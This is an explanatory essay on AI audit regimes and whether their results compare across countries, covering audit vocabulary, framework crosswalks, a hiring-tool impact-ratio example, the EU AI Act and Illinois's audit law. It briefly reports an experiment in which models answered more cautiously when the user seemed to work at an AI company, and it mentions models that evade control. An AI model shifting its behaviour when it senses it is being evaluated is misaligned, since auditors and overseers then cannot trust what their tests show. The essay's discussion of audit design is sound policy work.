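# AI audit regimes, and whether one framework can give comparable results across countries

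## What an AI audit is and what makes two audits comparable

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Some governments require audits by law, some companies commission them to manage their own risks, and non-profit groups carry them out to inform the public. The method comes from older fields such as financial accounting and worker safety. Research on AI auditing is recent, and *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) traces the field to a single 2014 article. An audit regime is the set of rules and bodies that decide who must undergo an audit, by whom, against what criteria and with what consequences. Countries are building these regimes separately, while AI companies sell the same systems in many countries.

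A regulator may soon have to decide what a company's clean audit report from another country, the United States, proves. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates for commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had made in an accord in September. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts on time may spend the first month with no such standards to audit against.

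Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord defines neither who may carry out the assessments nor what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, though this is more a reason to question her remedy than her observation. She imagines an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favourable report. If the major risks lie outside that scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A foreign regulator could make the same mistake.

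### The vocabulary

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary. Conformity assessment is its broadest term and covers any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection, certification and a company's check of its own product. An audit is one type of conformity assessment. The auditor gathers relevant information about a product, process, service or management system and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements set in advance.

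After the audit, someone reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements have been met, and may issue a statement of conformity. This is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a formal finding, under separate standards, that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. Because it assesses the certifier rather than the certified AI system or company, an accredited auditor can still have audited the wrong thing. ISO/IEC also caution that a statement of conformity does not in itself give a legal guarantee, which the regulator in our case should keep in mind.

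An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI system does, such as asking a language model several hundred questions and counting the true answers. The score becomes evidence in an audit once somebody has set a passing score. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" more broadly, to mean measuring organisations as well as systems. They distinguish it from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They argue that audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should do both, with deep access to non-public information.

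*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires an effective external audit to end in a determined outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. Many audits do not aim for one. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with rules fixed in advance, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Strictly, a purely open-ended search falls outside the ISO/IEC definition, because nobody specified the requirements first. It may be better for finding dangers that no rule-maker foresaw, but it is a poor basis for comparison, because two risk audits that report different dangers may both be right.

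The terminology of AI audits varies widely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technical checks and uses "assurance" for technical and process checks together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) groups together audits of particular uses, certification of models by private bodies, government approval before release, and assessments by outsiders working inside AI companies.

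The most troublesome disagreement is over who counts as a third party. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, first-party work is done by the provider or anyone under its control, including a consultant it hires to run its internal audit. Second-party work is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer or a regulator acting for the public. Third-party work is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC warn readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which argues for audits by researchers and civil society in the EU, classifies auditors under contract to the developer as second parties and only those without a contract as third parties.

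The work of the firm that one of the six companies is to hire by 31 December could be classified in three ways. If the firm is independent, ISO/IEC would class its work as third-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would class it as second-party. Without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* would class it as self-assessment. The regulator abroad learns little from the label and needs to know who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can stop publication.

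"Policing" and "benchmarking" are also ambiguous. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the September accord as "police yourselves". Policing AI, in this sense, means supervising the companies that make or use it and enforcing rules on them, not the use of AI by police forces. "Benchmarking" can mean scoring AI systems against a framework or a fixed set of tasks, or comparing countries' laws, regulators and penalties, and people often confuse the two. A country with a demanding law may still have AI systems that behave badly, so a buyer cannot judge any one product by the law's high rank.

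### Model, application and organisation

A report also depends on what the auditor examined. Suppose a developer trains a language model, and a software firm uses it to build an assistant that helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first. Mökander and colleagues propose three audits of this arrangement. An audit of the model tests its capabilities and limits after training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. They suggest testing performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. An audit of the application checks whether the hospital assistant's purpose is lawful and tracks its effects over time. An audit of the organisation, which they call a governance audit, examines the developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility, and requires access to staff and internal documents.

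Findings at one level do not necessarily carry over to another. TruthfulQA tests a model's truthfulness with 817 questions from 38 fields, but even a strong score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field such as emergency medicine. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging overall risk from one part in isolation. They want auditors of frontier developers to examine the whole organisation, since a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a developer's good procedures that the hospital assistant works.

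The levels support one another. Continuous monitoring of an application requires the developer to have a monitoring plan, which an auditor can confirm only by examining the organisation. But a regulator who asks about the hospital assistant and receives an audit of the underlying model has, at best, part of an answer. Two audits can be compared only if they examine the same kind of object.

### Four things that must match

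Two audits are comparable only if they match in their criteria, their measurement, the quality of the auditors and the consequences of the result. They match closely enough if the remaining differences would not have changed the verdict.

For example, suppose auditors in two countries, A and B, examine the same version of a hiring tool that selects applicants for interview. Among last year's applicants, the tool selected 50% of the men and 42% of the women, so the women's selection rate was 0.84 times the men's.

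Two audits of the same tool can reach opposite verdicts even if only their criteria differ. If country A accepts any ratio of at least 0.80 and country B requires 0.90, a tool that scores 0.84 passes in A and fails in B, though neither auditor has made a mistake. The results are still easy to compare if A's report gives the figure as well as the verdict, because B's regulator can check the figure against its own threshold. Comparison is harder when the criteria are of different kinds. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), an auditor's baseline may consist of technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. A finding of technical accuracy can't be converted into a finding of legal compliance by calculation.

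Even if both countries use the 0.80 threshold, their results can differ because their auditors measure differently. The auditor in A might test the tool on last year's real applicants and get 0.84, while the auditor in B tests it on invented applicants and gets 0.76. Real audits differ by more than this because auditors have different levels of access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an audit of the social network's recommendation system done from outside, with only part of the code. Internal audit frameworks rely on engineers to answer questions and hand over design documents. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that comparison over time or between research approaches is possible only where people share an understanding of what the audit process should be.

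The auditor's identity can affect the results of a language model audit. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published by Krywko in September 2026, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Two auditors asking the same questions could therefore get different results if they introduced themselves differently. Results can also depend on the date of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. Separate experiments are needed to measure reproducibility, which is how closely different teams agree when they follow the same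 method.

Auditor quality means both competence and independence. Suppose that A and B now share the threshold and the written method, and that the employer's data leave out everyone who withdrew an application. The auditor in A notices, asks for the missing records and finds that the ratio falls to 0.78. The auditor in B, whose firm helped to design the tool, does not ask and reports 0.84. Competence is hard to supply even where nobody has a conflict of interest. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, four grades of confidence in an audit's findings, but the reliability of a grade depends on the quality of the auditors who award it.

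Consequences belong in this list because they affect which reports a foreign regulator sees, even though they cannot change the finding of any single audit. Suppose that equally good auditors in A and B apply the same threshold and method, and both find a failing ratio of 0.76. In A the employer must stop using the tool and the report becomes public. In B the report stays confidential and the employer may hire another auditor. A passing report from B might therefore be the third attempt, after two undisclosed failures, while a passing report from A is the only one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

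Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that others have to act on, and so do not ensure accountability. A duty to audit can therefore change little. For example, CDT judge that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

Experience with audits outside AI supports all four conditions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on studies of audits in other fields and lists these problems: auditors who depended on the audited company to select or pay them, auditors who struggled to get access, vague performance standards, and companies that used non-disclosure agreements to hide findings.

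### What the published proposals look like

Much of the research literature would not meet these conditions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviews system integration audits in AI, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another, with their surroundings and with other AI systems. These audits are modelled on aviation, where integration failures contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people. The reviewers screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

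Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed or sketched an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. They proposed more than 28 different approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations and plug-ins. Across all 58, the reviewers counted 33 qualities for auditors to assess. The average document named seven, and one named 18. Technical performance was the most common, appearing in 69% of documents, while fairness appeared in 31%, so two documents may have few criteria in common. Some also misidentified what they were auditing. For example, one audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only the models' performance.

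Only 44.8% of the 58 documents used the word "auditor", and over half specified no explicit auditor role. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, in which the people who built or run the system help to judge it. Fewer than 5%, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard or certification. About a third (34.5%) produced a pass-or-fail or similar result. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

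The figures come from database searches that ended in November 2024 and covered only English-language work, most of it academic. They therefore miss the activity of 2025 and 2026 and probably under-represent what commercial auditors do for clients. A review of hiring audits or of certified management systems might find more consistent practice. For frontier models, however, Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

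## Choosing the criteria for a common framework

Two auditors are unlikely to agree if they judge against different criteria, so the designers of a common regime have to choose the criteria first. A criterion is usable only if some evidence would show that a company had failed it. Five published frameworks are the main candidates for a common set of criteria, and most of their requirements concern what companies or auditors do, not how well an AI system works.

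### What the candidates ask for

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any sector. It has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST divides these functions into more specific outcomes, such as evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

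An auditor could check that the evaluation took place and that the records exist. The auditor would find it harder to judge whether the results were good enough, because NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation will bear to reach its goals. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves. Two companies could therefore follow the framework and find the same fault in the same system, and one could withdraw it while the other went on selling it.

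The Hiroshima framework is a common questionnaire for reporting on the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched the questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the answers. Developers describe in their own words how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. An auditor could check whether an answer is true, but a developer that truthfully reports weak testing has still filled in the form correctly.

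ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023, sets requirements that a company can fail. The company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, run internal audits and correct the faults they find. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the company must declare which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. A certifier, which must itself meet ISO/IEC 42006, can check all this through documents and interviews and refuse a certificate if something important is missing.

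EN 18286 has a narrower purpose. It describes the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI, a category that includes hiring tools. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in summer 2026 as the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The October 2025 draft, which accompanies CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers an AI system from design and data management to monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, though the wording may have changed before publication.

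Under the draft, the provider also needs a written strategy for meeting the Act's essential requirements. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each requirement, the provider may rely on a harmonised standard, specifications the Commission has adopted, another standard, or its own technical solution. An auditor can check that the strategy covers every requirement, but the provider may have devised the test that shows whether its tool is accurate enough.

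The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, has written criteria for audits themselves. IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) is the work of 16 experts from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. They reviewed 78 articles, 21 documents from industry associations and standards bodies, and policies from 20 countries, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. The experts deliberated for nine months. Such panels build consensus through consultations, meetings and peer review, according to IPIE's *Scientific Panels*. This process is a reasonable way to learn what experts agree on, but it cannot show whether two teams applying the framework would reach the same result.

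IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that existing audits rarely involve independent auditors, provide sufficient evidence or account for global impacts. According to IPIE, most audits take place in North America and Europe, are published in English and cover effects in those regions. It recommends four main changes: independent and highly qualified auditors, full access to models and data, attention to effects in different cultures and especially in the Global South, and public findings. IPIE also wants audits to cover the whole supply chain, starting with the mining of rare earths.

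These features would help a regulator judge an audit report from abroad, since the regulator could check who the auditor was and what access the company gave. They do not provide a pass mark for a hiring tool, so a country that adopted the IPIE framework would still need criteria for judging the AI systems.

### Management systems and product safety

The EU left the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, out of its harmonisation process because the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might nonetheless expect credit under the European standard, EN 18286, because both describe how a company should run its processes.

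The main difference is whose risks count. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If a vendor's hiring tool wrongly rejects many older applicants and few of them learn why, the risk to the vendor may be small because hardly anyone complains. Under the European draft, the same fault could be serious, because the severity of a risk to rights depends partly on how many people it affects and whether the damage is reversible.

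ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so its auditor should find the older applicants mentioned somewhere in the files. But the company decides whether the effect is acceptable, using criteria it set itself, and an auditor who disagrees has little ground for failing a company that followed its own procedure. EN 18286 ties the judgement to the law. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, includes customers' expectations in its concept of quality. Smith adds that a European standard of this kind may not let providers pick controls from a list at will.

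An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 therefore checks whether a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, while an audit against EN 18286 checks whether the company's processes are fit to keep the AI systems it sells within EU law. EN 18286 serves a product-safety law, but it is still a management standard, and following it does not in itself show how often the hiring tool makes mistakes. For that, the EU relies on the provider's tests and technical documentation, and on further standards for matters such as accuracy and data.

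Conformity with EN 18286 does not always involve an outside assessor. Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems can check their own quality management systems, while notified bodies assess those behind remote biometric identification. If the maker of a hiring tool reports that it conforms to EN 18286, a foreign regulator may therefore have only the maker's own assessment to rely on.

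### Building a crosswalk

A company that already meets one framework will want to know how much of the next one it has covered. A crosswalk is meant to show this. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to one, and the European draft has annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. A careful crosswalk takes five steps:

1. Fix the edition of each document. NIST is revising its framework, so a table based on version 1.0 may soon be out of date.
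2. Split each document into single requirements. "Assess and document risks" is two requirements, because a company can do one without the other.
3. For each requirement, note who must act, on what, to what threshold and with what evidence, and whether the law compels them.
4. Match the requirements, and label each match as equal, broader, narrower or partly overlapping.
5. List whatever has no match, in both documents. A table that starts from ISO/IEC 42001 and stops there will miss any European requirement that has no counterpart in it.

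Skipping the third step and matching clauses by subject is faster and produces a table that looks much the same but is far less reliable.

Almost any table that matches clauses by subject would include risk assessment, but the frameworks define risk differently. NIST defines it as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which may also be good or bad. In the European draft, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with fundamental rights. If a vendor of software that screens applicants met the ISO clause with a thorough study of threats and opportunities for its sales, such a table would also credit it with meeting the European clause, even though the vendor might not have considered the applicants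 at all.

Two frameworks that use the word "risk" may also set different thresholds for it. Both may require a company to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but one may let the company define "acceptable" while the other leaves that to a regulator. A crosswalk needs a separate column to record this difference.

"Scope" is equally difficult because the two documents define it differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets the boundary of its own management system, which may cover only one division. In the European draft, scope means a set of AI systems and the boundaries around them. If the certified division did not build the hiring tool, the certificate is irrelevant to that tool, however well the clauses match.

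Another criterion is legal force. Two companies might have identical internal procedures, but one that stops following the voluntary NIST framework has changed its policy, whereas a provider that fails to report a serious incident under the AI Act may have broken the law.

Errors build up when people chain crosswalks together. Someone might match the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 because both consider benefits as well as harms, and then match ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286 because both require work on risk. Anyone following the two links could then count a study of a system's benefits as a study of its dangers. Comparing every pair of frameworks directly avoids this but takes more work, because five frameworks make ten pairs and each pair needs rechecking whenever either document changes.

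Shared definitions would remove some of the confusion. ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024) reports a UN advisory body's proposal for an AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. The exchange might have many definitions to reconcile, since the European draft alone defines "performance" twice, once as a measurable result and once as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Even if countries agreed on every definition, they could still set different thresholds.

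### What number must a hiring tool reach?

Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 30 / 50 = 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool falls below that threshold, and would have to select 40% of the first group to reach it.

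The rule does not settle whether the employer has broken the law. An employer can argue that its selection method is necessary for the job, and the ratio means little when there are few applicants. With ten applicants in each group, the tool would have selected three from one and five from the other. Drawing eight names at random from all 20 would produce a gap at least that wide about 65% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the tool would have selected 300 and 500, and a gap that wide would almost never arise by chance. A report that gives only the ratio does not let readers tell these cases apart.

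None of the five frameworks supplies a number to replace 0.8.

| Framework | What an auditor could check about the tool | Passing impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Whether the organisation evaluated bias and recorded the results | None; the organisation sets its tolerance unless a law or guideline does |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company assessed effects on applicants and followed its own procedure | None; the company sets its risk criteria |
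| EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) | Whether the provider has a strategy and processes for meeting the AI Act's requirements | None in the quality-system clauses |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Whether a developer's published answers are true | None |
| IPIE framework | Whether the auditor was independent, had full access and published the findings | None |

Even a law written specifically for hiring tools may set no pass mark. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit in the year before its use. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios and the employer to publish them, but set no minimum. An employer in New York could publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and still comply with the audit law, though other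 anti-discrimination laws would continue to apply.

Leaving the number out is defensible. The JRC argues that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, but they can require the provider to show that the ones it chose are suitable. The same reasoning applies to fairness, because the impact ratio is only one way to measure it.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 36 qualified in the first and 60 in the second. The tool selects 27 qualified and 3 unqualified applicants from the first group, and 45 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from the second. The totals are still 30 and 50, and the ratio is still 0.6, but a qualified applicant in either group has a 75% chance of being selected. By that measure the tool treats the groups equally, unless the employer's idea of "qualified" was unfair to the first group. An auditor told only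 to "evaluate fairness" could report either result.

However, if each provider chooses and justifies its own metric and threshold, two honest audits of similar tools may have no figures in common. A common framework could avoid this by requiring every auditor to report the same few basic figures, whatever else the provider prefers to measure.

### One set of criteria for every country?

The argument for universal criteria starts with the number of rules companies already face. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 200 US laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and say companies do not know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. More consistent rules would make trade easier, help newcomers enter markets and stop multinational firms from seeking out the most lenient country. Google's philanthropic arm paid for this work,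 and a company like Google stands to save a good deal from uniform rules. But the burden is real, and probably heavier for small firms, which cannot keep a compliance team in every market.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) similarly warns that largely country-specific efforts to require audits are likely to repeat the failures of overlapping regulation in other fields. Another argument for common criteria is fairness. An AI system built in one country affects people in others, and if auditors apply only national criteria, the effects on people elsewhere may go unchecked. The IPIE panel found this gap in its review.

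Countries do not all protect the same rights. The European draft describes fundamental rights as universal, but defines them as the rights protected by EU law, including those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. It adds that individual countries may have further requirements. An auditor outside the EU could therefore apply the standard faithfully and still check for different rights from the ones that country protects.

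Governments also disagree about values, and they change their minds. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The revision is still under way. A framework that one government can edit makes a poor universal standard, because a country that had copied it into its own audit rules would have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

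Risks also differ, and NIST holds that the acceptable level depends heavily on context and use. Some concerns hardly appear in the existing criteria. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), which presents the IPIE panel's work, singles out insecure work and Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves. A universal list drawn today from the most common criteria would probably omit both. Groups within one country also want different things from an audit. According to IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), governments generally check legal compliance, businesses manage risk, and civil society groups weigh good against harm.

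The case for universal criteria is stronger for evidence than for verdicts. Two governments can agree on how to count applicants and calculate the ratio even if they disagree about whether a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable. If they agree only that hiring tools must be "fair", they can still reach opposite results.

### A common core with national additions

The usual compromise is a shared core to which each country adds its own requirements. IPIE wants a standard set of protocols from which countries can build tailored audits, rather than identical audits everywhere. NIST already takes this approach across uses of AI, with profiles that adapt its general framework. It published a profile for generative AI in 2024 and released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

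A common core of requirements can reduce the number of checks a company faces. Suppose four countries each have 25 requirements, 20 of which are the same in all four. Four separate audits would require 100 checks. If all four countries accept one audit of the core, the company faces 20 shared checks plus five for each country, or 40 in total. But a tool that passes the core has still not passed in any country, and the five checks remaining in each may be the difficult ones.

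For the hiring tool, such a core might require every auditor to report the tool's version, the source of the data, the number of applicants and selections in each group, and the impact ratio. Country A might then require a ratio of at least 0.8, while country B accepts a lower one if the employer can justify it. The two countries could still reach different verdicts, but neither regulator would need to order a new test.

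A common framework can give comparable results only if both countries let the auditor collect the same data. France, for example, tightly restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, so an auditor there may be unable to fill in a table that a US regulator considers basic. The framework would have to treat "not measured" as a separate result, which nobody should read as a pass. Countries may also count different groups, and a ratio for men and women cannot substitute for one based on ethnicity.

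National additions can also conflict. If country A requires the vendor to adjust scores to close the gap between groups and country B forbids adjustments based on group membership, the vendor would have to sell two versions of the tool, and an audit of one would be weak evidence about the other. Deletions are worse for comparison, because if a government removes bias from its copy of the core, its auditors may stop collecting the figures that the other countries need. The participating countries would therefore need to agree on a minimum set of criteria that none may remove.

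The EU's treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 partly tests the idea. The JRC thought some of the international standard's clauses could be useful in the European one, despite their different aims, and the annex in the European draft helps companies reuse work they have already done. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may already have staff training, document control and a procedure for internal audits. It still has to show how it will meet each essential requirement of the AI Act, monitor its products after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. The shared part saves paperwork, but the European additions contain most of what would determine whether a hiring tool is acceptable.

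## What the law in each country requires

Few laws require an AI company to hire an outside auditor. Most require the company to assess itself and then keep the results, file them with a regulator or publish them. A reader abroad could mistake any of the resulting documents for an audit report, so a regulator who receives one needs to know which law required it. The EU and Illinois have the most detailed rules. The EU regulates many everyday uses of AI, such as hiring tools, mainly through self-assessment, while Illinois requires outside audits, but only of the largest developers.

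### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs a third-party assessment.

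Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment by one of two routes before selling it. Under internal control, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, enters the system in an EU database. Providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones take this route, including makers of hiring tools.

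The other route is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do this. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, require more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model only after trying every other reasonable means of checking. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and then audits the quality management system periodically.

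A provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally has to go to a notified body. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and whoever carries out that procedure also checks the AI requirements. A notified body for medical devices would therefore check a diagnostic system's training data and human oversight along with its clinical evidence.

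Harmonised standards also help providers that assess themselves. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Once EN 18286 is cited, for example, a vendor that follows it could rely on the presumption for its quality management system but not for the accuracy of its hiring tool.

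Under the Act, if a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the place and setting of its intended use, authorities also presume that the data suit that setting. A vendor that tested its tool only on applicants in Ohio could hardly rely on this presumption for employers in Poland, however careful its American auditor had been.

The provider must keep the full file for ten years and hand it to national authorities that give reasons for asking. The public sees only the database entry. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the authorities of the results. This duty does not apply to an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool.

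### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath a chatbot. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. Its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Notified bodies have no role in this, and the Act itself does not require an external audit.

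Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for these models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it make further commitments. For each model with systemic risk, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards. They also agree to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The exception for a failed search is lenient while evaluators remain scarce. The evaluators test the model's behaviour and do not decide whether the company has complied with the Act.

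Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it made no commitment under the code about external evaluators.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

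The EU changed the timetable for high-risk systems in summer 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Accounts differ on when it adopted the change, but the Official Journal text shows that Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which the EU's legal database lists as the date of signature. Accounts that give June are nearly right, since Parliament's position already matched the final act, according to the European Parliament (2026). The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

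The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin later than first planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. For hiring tools and other uses listed in Annex III, the start date moved 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, it moved 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties generally don't apply to high-risk systems sold before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

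According to the regulation, the problem was that standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The EU had, in effect, made assessment a legal duty before the criteria and the assessors were ready, and other governments planning an audit regime could easily do the same.

Some other amendments affect what an assessor will examine. AI now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a feature that merely makes a machine more convenient does not qualify. The Commission may also limit some AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. An assessor would then have to look for the same safeguard under the product law.

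For the hiring tool, the most useful amendment expands who may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. An employer may now have a legal basis for collecting data that only the vendor could have collected before, which makes it more feasible to audit the tool in use.

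### The annual audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only developers with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year have to undergo the audit. The EU's computing threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so a start-up could have heavy duties under EU law without needing an audit in Illinois.

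The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The audit would not cover a hiring tool that rejected every woman who applied.

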